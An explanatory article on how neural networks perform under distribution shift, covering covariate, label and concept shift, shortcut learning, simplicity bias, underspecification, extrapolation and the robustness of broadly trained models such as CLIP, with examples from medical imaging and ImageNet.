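# How neural networks perform outside the conditions they were trained on

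## What does it mean for a network to be outside its training distribution?

A neural network is a program whose output depends on adjustable numbers, often millions of them. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the errors, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce those errors. People use neural networks to read medical scans, identify animals in photographs and steer cars. The training examples come from particular hospitals, cameras, cities or years, and people often use the trained network on data from other sources or times. Each source or set of conditions is called a domain. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the study of how well a network performs in domains that supplied none of its training examples.

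Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, cut into small square patches. The task is to say whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network on 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals. The network was right on 96.6% of other patches from those hospitals, though this figure may be slightly high because they also used those patches to pick the best version of the network. At the two remaining hospitals it was right 78.7% and 67.3% of the time. The task was the same, but laboratories differ in how they process and stain tissue and in which scanners they use. In radiology, the systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* also found lower performance on outside data in all six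 studies it covered.

The patches used to set the network's numbers are its training data. Test data are used only to measure accuracy. A test score predicts performance in use only if every example, whether in training, testing or use, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. This assumption is usually called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), and it failed at the two new hospitals. Their patches were out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they came from a different probability distribution than the training patches. The difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. The shift gap is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domains, which was −17.9 and −29.3 percentage points at the two hospitals.

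A shift gap can partly reflect luck and the difficulty of the new data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, the benchmark that set up this hospital test, reported 70.3% at the harder hospital for nearly the same recipe, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeat runs. They illustrate difficulty with the task of counting wheat heads in field photographs. Some regions plant more densely, and crowded heads are harder to find even for a network trained in that region. To account for this, they keep the test set fixed where the data allow it, and compare a network trained without the new domain against one whose training included some of it.

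### Risk and ordinary training

Write X for the input (a patch), Y for the label (tumour or not) and P for their joint distribution in the training domains. A network is then a function f from inputs to predictions, and a loss ℓ(f(X), Y) scores how bad a prediction is. The risk of f is its expected loss:

R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the risk is just the error rate. Nobody knows P exactly, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training examples instead:

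(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With several training domains, ERM pools their data. The method works because an average over many independent draws from P is close to the expectation under P. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* points out that ERM's well-known guarantees apply when training and test data share a domain. Let Q be the distribution at a new hospital. The formula doesn't include Q, so lowering R(f; P) lowers R(f; Q) only if the two domains have the right things in common.

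### Kinds of shift

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

One can generate a labeled example by drawing an input and then a label for it, or by drawing a label and then an input that fits it. Each step has its own probability distribution, and the classic kinds of shift change the distribution for one step while keeping the other fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(Y|X), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same.

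Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). If the disease looks the same on X-rays from both places, this is a pure label shift. If an X-ray's appearance is ten times as likely with pneumonia as without it, then by Bayes' rule the patient has an 84% chance of having pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11% chance at the NIH.

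Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of food stamps, the American food-aid programme. Eligibility rules vary by state, so a household may receive food stamps in one state while an identical household in another does not.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In their summary, Reddy and colleagues count any change in P(X) as covariate shift, whatever else changes. The categories also overlap, since the label shift in the pneumonia example changed P(Y|X) as well. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common problems, and analyses shifts that combine the two.

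A newer distinction, from *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), is between diversity shift and correlation shift. Under diversity shift, the new domain contains kinds of input never seen in training, while under correlation shift the inputs are familiar but a link between some feature and the label weakens or reverses. A link that is predictive in the training data but may not hold elsewhere is called a spurious correlation. The standard toy example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, in which colour correlates with the label in training and the correlation reverses in the test data.

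Ye and colleagues put numbers on both. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with density p(z) in training and q(z) in the new domain. Diversity shift is

½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one domain,

and correlation shift is

½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values that occur in both, with the sum running over the labels y.

Diversity shift and correlation shift each lie between 0 and 1. Suppose red and green digits are equally common in training and test. Red digits carry the label "1" 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test, and green digits do the reverse. Diversity shift is then 0 and correlation shift is 0.8.

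By these measures, the shift in the Camelyon17 hospital data is mainly diversity shift. More surprisingly, Ye and colleagues measured a clear correlation shift between ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and its near-copy ImageNet-V2. People can barely see a difference between the two, but networks do worse on the copy. A diversity shift doesn't have to involve extreme inputs. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) create one by removing a compact region from the middle of a dataset and testing on that region.

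Correlation shift can also affect tissue images. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on top of six large networks pretrained on such images. They varied how strongly diagnosis was associated with hospital in the training slides, from no association to the maximum, and kept the number of slides fixed. The test slides had no association. Accuracy fell as the training association grew, steeply in most set-ups. Because only the association in the training slides varied, this is good evidence that the classifiers relied on traces of the hospital in the images. However, the experiments used only two hospitals per dataset, and the researchers imposed the association themselves.

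### Generalising, adapting and detecting

Research on distribution shift has different goals that are easy to confuse. In domain generalisation, as Koh and colleagues define it, the training and test domains do not overlap, so the network must perform in a domain that contributed no training data. They treat subpopulation shift separately, as a milder case in which every test domain appeared in training but in different proportions.

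Domain adaptation allows the use of some data from the new domain, often without labels. A standard example is a spam filter trained on many people's email and then adjusted to one new user, who may have marked a few messages by hand. The tumour study by Vadlamani and colleagues is also about adaptation. It uses between 25 and 500 labelled patches from the new hospitals to correct the original network's predictions.

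OOD detection aims only to identify unfamiliar inputs, so that the system can raise an alarm or hand over to a person. These inputs may belong to classes absent from training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the appearance of such classes semantic shift, and no classifier with a fixed list of answers can label them correctly. Success at detection does not guarantee success at generalisation, or vice versa. A network may classify a strange-looking image correctly, making the alarm unnecessary. Under a pure correlation shift, the classifier can fail while a detector that examines one input at a time has little to find, because each red or green digit looks ordinary by itself.

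### Causal terms

Much of the debate over how to make networks robust uses causal terms. In a causal graph, nodes stand for variables and arrows for direct influences. An intervention is an outside change to one variable or mechanism of the process that generates the data, such as a hospital's switch to a new scanner. A causal feature is an input that influences Y, as a patient's age influences the risk of pneumonia. An anti-causal feature is an input that Y influences, such as the cloudy area that pneumonia produces on an X-ray.

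A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and Y. The hospital can be one, because it affects how an X-ray looks and is correlated with how sick the patients are. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They also tried a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. On the pooled data, this rule ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 86% of the time.

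These graphs also show where the kinds of shift come from. Reddy and colleagues consider an unrecorded variable U whose distribution differs between domains. If U influences X and X influences Y, the result is covariate shift, and P(Y|X) is invariant, meaning it stays the same in every domain considered. If U influences Y and Y influences X, the result is label shift, and P(X|Y) is invariant. If U influences both X and Y, all the factors can change at once, and pooling data from different domains can then be badly misleading. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rises with X inside every domain, but the line that best fits the pooled data slopes downward. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

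### What theory can promise

Without assumptions about how the domains are related, a network's performance in training guarantees nothing about its performance in a new domain. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that if a region of inputs never occurs in training, the training distribution leaves P(Y|X) undetermined there. For example, two worlds could agree on every input the training domains can produce and give opposite yes-or-no labels to all the rest. Both worlds yield the same training data, so a training method produces the same network in both, and that network's error rates on the uncovered inputs in the two worlds add up to 100%. More data from the training domains would not help. The network can also fail on inputs that did occur in training, because concept shift can change their labels.

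The best-known result in the field therefore gives a relative guarantee. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider yes-or-no classifiers f from some fixed family and prove that

R(f; Q) ≤ R(f; P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The error in the new domain is at most the sum of the error in the old domain, a distance d between the domains, and the error λ of the best joint model. The distance d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree in one domain and how often they disagree in the other. λ is the smallest sum of old-domain and new-domain error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

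To prove the bound, let g be the best joint classifier. In the new domain, f's error rate is at most g's error rate plus the rate at which f and g disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds its old-domain value by at most ½ d(P, Q). In the old domain, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the error rates of f and g. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Estimating this kind of distance requires no labels from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does no better than chance, the domains are close as far as that family of classifiers is concerned. For modern networks, however, the resulting bound can be too loose to be useful. A network that identifies the hospital almost without fail, like the one Zech and colleagues built, makes ½ d(P, Q) about 0.999, so the bound only limits the error rate to a figure near 100%. The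 actual drop in performance was much smaller than this worst case. A pneumonia network trained on NIH X-rays ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 75% of the time on new NIH X-rays and 70% of the time on those from Mount Sinai.

Later theorists replaced λ with a direct measure of concept shift. Chen and Xia show that this measure has no definite value when one domain contains inputs that the other lacks. They instead pair each old input with new inputs close to it and compare their labels. The resulting bound assumes that the network's output changes gradually with its input, and estimating the bound requires labelled data from both domains.

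The term λ has the same practical drawback, since measuring it requires labels from the new domain. On the WILDS datasets that allowed the comparison, Koh and colleagues found that networks trained on a mixture of old and new data did well on both. A good joint model therefore existed in those cases, but training on the old domains alone had not produced it.

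## Why do networks that do well in training fail elsewhere?

There are four main explanations for why a network that does well in its training domains can fail in new ones. The network may learn a cue that works only in the training domains (shortcut learning), or it may learn the simplest cue when better ones are available (simplicity bias). Many different networks may fit the training data equally well, including some that fail in new domains (underspecification). The function a network learns may also be wrong outside the range of its training data (extrapolation). A single failure can have several of these causes, but they need different remedies.

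### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a rule that predicts labels well in the training domains, including on fresh test data from them, but fails under other conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using simple pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. The network had learned to classify the pictures by position. A person would go by shape, but nothing in the training data favoured shape over position. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) favours any cue that lowers the average training error, regardless of why the cue works.

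The chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied offered a shortcut of this kind, since a network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and the hospital predicted pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues point out that some of the X-rays showed a metal token specific to the hospital, but the pneumonia networks may not have relied on it. The controlled tissue experiments by Carretero and colleagues are stronger evidence that networks use traces of the hospital.

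Shortcuts can also affect language models. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) further trained three sizes of the Llama 3 model on data with planted flaws. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date and wrong answers did not. Each flaw affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. Across nine datasets and three training methods, accuracy on a wider range of questions often fell when the share rose to 90%. It fell sharply when nearly all the approved answers were "no answer", but stayed level or rose slightly in some arithmetic set-ups. The study had no clean training set for comparison, so the results don't show how much harm the 10% share did.

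The audio benchmark *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixes target sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells, then gives classifiers one or five labelled examples of each target sound. Many methods lost much of their accuracy when the backgrounds no longer matched those in the labelled examples. Using large pretrained audio models did not remove the problem.

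### The coloured digits, with numbers

The coloured digits make it possible to calculate why ERM selects a shortcut. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped the label at random for a quarter of the images, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. They coloured the images so that colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

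Following *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), one can reduce each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. If the two training domains are the same size, colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled data. Suppose shape and colour point to different labels, and both labels are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the odds that colour is right are

(0.85 / 0.15) ÷ (0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.9,

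which is a probability of about 65%. The rule with the lowest expected error in training therefore follows colour every time. Shape affects how confident the prediction should be but never changes the answer. This rule is right 85% of the time in the training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain.

Real networks came close to this. Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy with ERM in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain, a shift gap of −70.3 points. The training figure exceeds 85% presumably because the network memorised some individual images. The same training on greyscale images gave 73.5% in the training domains and 73.0% in the test domain. Removing colour lowered training accuracy by about 14 points and raised test accuracy by about 56.

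One could object that the network made no mistake. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves write that machines "justifiably inherit" the biases in their data. A statistician given the same pooled data and told to minimise average error would also have relied on colour. On this view, the fault lies in the data or the objective. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, blames the objective, arguing that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does not reward separating causal from spurious features within a single domain.

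Some medical cases fit this objection. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that the photograph doesn't contain, in which case the most accurate predictor on those data has to use the ink. That predictor would still be of little help to a doctor who has not yet judged the lesion.

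The objection is largely right about the coloured digits, but pooling the data hides the fact that colour's accuracy differed between the two training domains while shape's did not. Methods that seek invariance use such differences. The objection doesn't explain the stars and moons, because shape and position predicted the label equally well in that data. It also fails when a network relies on a cue that is less accurate than another available in the data.

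### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) constructed such a case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. In their main synthetic datasets, each example is a list of 50 numbers. One of these is a simple cue, positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. The others are complex cues, along each of which the two classes occupy alternating bands. With seven bands, a classifier needs six thresholds.

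Shah and colleagues tested which cues a trained network relied on by shuffling a cue's values among the test examples and leaving everything else unchanged. When every cue predicted the label perfectly, the networks did no better than guessing after the simple cue was shuffled, but shuffling all the complex cues at once made no difference. This was true even with 249 complex cues and one simple one.

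The researchers then made the simple cue less reliable, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time while each seven-band cue still predicted it perfectly. The networks scored 94% to 95% on test data and still relied only on the simple cue, even though it was the less accurate predictor. When the researchers removed that cue from the data, the same networks reached 100%. The networks could therefore learn the better rule from this data, but training did not find it while the simple cue was present. An extensive search over training settings did not help.

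The likely reason is gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's numbers, or weights. A simple cue pushes the weights in a consistent direction from the start. With a banded cue, examples of one class lie on both sides of the other, so their pushes largely cancel at first. Once the network has used the simple cue to remove most of its error, little error remains to drive further learning. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks trained with cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers, tend to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Shah and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer trained on a simple cue and a three-band cue, the weights on the simple cue grow large while those on the banded cue barely move from their random starting values.

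They found the same pattern with images. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a vehicle below, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicles alone.

How far this carries over to natural data is less certain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that such demonstrations used partly synthetic data because the field lacked a general definition of a feature. They supply a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than those in common use. Shah and colleagues' explanation of failures under distribution shift also depends on the hypothesis that spurious cues tend to be simple, which is plausible for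 a metal token on an X-ray or the grass behind a cow. Simplicity bias may also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm even with balanced data, when one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's.

### Underspecification

If several cues are about equally predictive and equally easy to learn, arbitrary details of the training run can determine which one a network uses. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do about equally well on in-distribution test data. These networks may behave very differently on data from other distributions, so the usual test score is not enough to choose between them.

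Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as the network's starting weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. Pairs of copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

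D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They trained ten networks on images from the United States and India, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. They then tested the networks on 3,712 standard test images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training. The networks' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a clinic that checked only the standard test set could not have foreseen the difference.

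The coloured digits are a different case, because their training data favour the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues argue that identically trained networks should then all fail in the same way. However, most of the drop in accuracy in their ImageNet experiment was also shared. Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the spread between copies. All 50 copies had the same architecture and presumably the same bias towards simple cues, so changing the seed explores only a few of the networks that fit the data equally well. The experiment shows that underspecification exists, but not how much of the shared drop it explains.

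### Extrapolation

An input can also lie outside the range of the training data, where the output depends on how the network's formula continues. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of such a unit is two straight pieces joined at a bend. The graph of a network of these units is also made of straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line beyond its last bend.

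*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a failure with a network trained to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. The true curve has slope 6 at x = 3, so a network that fits well there continues roughly along the line 6x − 9 beyond that point. This gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 51 instead of 100 at x = 10. The paper also tested a network with GELU, a smoother unit common in language models. At x = 200, that network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

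The lines can begin close to the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, consider a point at distance t from the origin in some direction v. For extremely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they prove that

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh as t grows,

where h is a further step in the same direction and β is a constant slope for that direction. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with ordinary ReLU networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

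These networks extrapolate in straight lines. Xu and colleagues prove that they can therefore extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear, provided the training data include points in every direction from the origin. They suggest that spurious correlations break this condition. For example, if camels appear only in deserts, the data contain no camels against other backgrounds, and the network may extrapolate wrongly even when the true relationship is simple.

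Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs of image and text networks often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell test data from training data. The pattern held across eight datasets, three loss functions and several architectures, with exceptions such as inputs crafted to deceive the network.

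Each layer of a neural network multiplies the signal it receives by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the weights respond mainly to directions that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. When they set the signal to zero near the end of trained networks, the biases alone produced nearly the best single answer to give for every input.

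Rocha and colleagues argue that the two findings apply to different settings. Outputs continue along a straight line when the network has few inputs, no upper limit on its output and no normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network. A classifier's probabilities cannot grow without limit, and normalisation also restrains the signal. The limit on probabilities can't be the full explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw the same drift towards a constant in networks that predicted unbounded scores. In both settings the output stops tracking the correct value, but the error is harder to notice when the output is a plausible constant than when it is an absurdly large number.

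### What each diagnosis implies for a remedy

If the training data favour a spurious cue, more data of the same kind will not help. Developers can instead collect examples that break the link, remove the cue as in the greyscale experiment, or tell the training algorithm which domain each example came from. They can also minimise the error of the worst-off group rather than the average error, as ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does, but this protects only the groups they have identified. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is always at least one group that causes a problem if it is left out. Either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups, so the method need not improve on it, or some optimal solution for those groups does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

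One proposed method needs no group labels. It takes a network trained with ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM), finds the directions in its internal signals where errors concentrate, and corrects the output only along those directions. It had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It beat ERM by 6.1 points on intensive-care records and by 0.9 on a registry of heart patients. These tests mostly concern groups that were present but neglected in training, so they are weaker evidence about entirely new domains.

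Countering simplicity bias requires changing how networks are trained, since the data may already contain better cues. Two popular techniques failed on Shah and colleagues' datasets. Averaging several networks did not help enough, because each one relied on the same simple cue. Networks trained on deliberately perturbed inputs also failed to use the complex cues. Geirhos and colleagues point to a modified loss function that can force a network to use all the available information.

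Underspecification makes it important to test candidate networks under the conditions that matter, such as a new camera, before choosing one. D'Amour and colleagues also recommend adding application-specific requirements to training. Their results suggest that this need not reduce in-distribution accuracy, because many networks do equally well on that measure and some of them may meet the requirements.

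The most direct way to reduce extrapolation errors is to extend the training data to cover the range expected in use. Developers can also build the right kind of formula into the network. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town can be found by adding the shortest distance to each neighbouring town to the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest total. If the network takes this minimum by design, its trainable parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks with suitable built-in operations and training data could find shortest paths on graphs of unfamiliar sizes. Building in a formula requires knowing the form of the solution in advance.

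It may be possible to make the output a network falls back on for unfamiliar inputs a safe one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. A network whose outputs drift towards the best constant guess on unfamiliar inputs will therefore tend to abstain, but this method offers no protection when the drift doesn't occur.

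## Do larger models trained on broader data lose less accuracy?

Larger and better-trained image networks are usually more accurate on unfamiliar photographs, but most of that improvement goes along with better accuracy on familiar ones. Training on broad data can improve accuracy on unfamiliar photographs further, though researchers disagree about how much of this extra improvement is generalisation and how much comes from training data that already resemble the test.

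### Two measurements from 2019

ImageNet's makers collected photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to check what each one showed. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process with the same instructions, using photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and collected 10,000 new test images. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

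Every network did worse on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best network and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, which dates from 2012. On CIFAR-10, the best network's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%.

An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent a decade tuning their networks to the same test images. If so, the newest networks should have gained little on fresh ones. But the ranking hardly changed, and on ImageNet the scores closely followed the line

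new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent. Each extra point on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. Some of this difficulty was an accident of selection. Workers' votes are a noisy guide to how clear an image is, and after a correction for the resulting bias only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on ImageNet remain unexplained.

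Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed *ObjectNet* (2019) as a harsher test. They asked workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and camera angle chosen at random. This breaks the usual link between an object and its surroundings and produces views that are rare in web photographs, such as a chair lying on its side. The collection has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On those shared classes, leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both tests, but the gap stayed large.

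### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how general the straight-line pattern is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from neural networks to much older methods, and plotted each model's accuracy in a new domain against its accuracy in the old one. They rescaled both axes with the function Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The rescaling stretches the ends of the scale, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain. The models then lay close to a line,

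Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on the ImageNet re-test and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. In experiments that varied model size, training time or the number of examples from the old domain, these changes moved a model along the line but not off it.

A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose inputs from two equally common classes cluster around the points μ and −μ in a space of many dimensions, with noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

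Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)).

If the new domain multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, the quantity inside the brackets is multiplied by α/γ, so the rescaled accuracies of all such classifiers lie on a line with slope α/γ. Miller and colleagues also let the new domain shift the clusters in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the shift barely affects accuracy, though it would if someone chose the direction with knowledge of the classifiers.

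With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that is right 95% of the time in the old domain scores 87.5% in the new one, and a classifier at 99% scores 94.8%. The better classifier loses 4.2 points and the other loses 7.5, though both follow the same line. A smaller shift gap is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to cope better with change.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that allows for this. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy in the new domain minus the accuracy the line predicts from its score in the old domain. On the ImageNet re-test, for example, a network with 76.2% on the original images should get about 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4%. If it gets 70%, its effective robustness is 5.6 points. Most of the techniques in their survey of 204 ImageNet models added no effective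 robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, which helped in several cases but did not remove most of the loss.

Some shifts produce no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In the Camelyon17 tumour data, Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The relationship also weakened when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, where a line explained only 44% of the variation. As their simple theoretical model predicts, that figure rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

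*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites an explanation for why models that are more accurate in the old domain are often more accurate in the new one. The explanation assumes that each input is about as likely in the new domain as in the old, and that weaker models are rarely right where stronger models are wrong. Many benchmarks come close to meeting these conditions because they contain only mild shifts. Teney and colleagues also found datasets in which the models that scored best in the old domain did worse in the new one.

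### CLIP and the pictures it trained on

The strongest early evidence for broad training came from CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet to match each picture with its caption (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short caption for each class and returns the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples from the task itself. The researchers compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a standard network that was trained on ImageNet and had the same accuracy on it.

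| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet re-test | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 25.2% | 60.2% |

On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet, ResNet-101 scores almost exactly as the trend across other models predicts, and CLIP scores nearly 6 points higher. On ObjectNet, CLIP leads ResNet-101 by about 40 points. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly.

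That last result suggests that CLIP's advantage may come partly from not having specialised. A zero-shot model has not been fitted to the old domain, so its training should not favour that domain over the new one. Miller and colleagues saw the same effect in networks trained only on ImageNet, which lost less accuracy between the old and new CIFAR-10 images than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary line on that test, and below those ImageNet networks.

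Miller and colleagues also studied networks trained first on ImageNet and then on the task, and the benefit depended on the task. With satellite images, training on ImageNet first raised accuracy in both domains but left the networks on the usual line relating the two accuracies. With photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, it put them on a different line. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows animals from many angles, which helps with a new camera position, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly above.

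*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested which parts of CLIP's training helped it keep its accuracy under new conditions. The study varied the possible causes separately, including the amount of data, the use of captions and the loss function. The diversity of the training images was the main cause, and the other factors added little or nothing.

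The 400 million web images used to train CLIP include many sketches, so sketches may be outside the training conditions of ResNet-101 but not those of CLIP. Radford and colleagues looked for near-copies of test images in CLIP's training data and found that these rarely changed the scores much, but a training image can help a lot without being a near-copy.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training images resemble the test images, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They took LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed images that were too similar to those in the test sets. The remaining images were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the reduced collection did worse on some test sets, but their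 accuracy stayed high overall, so close resemblance to the test images could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

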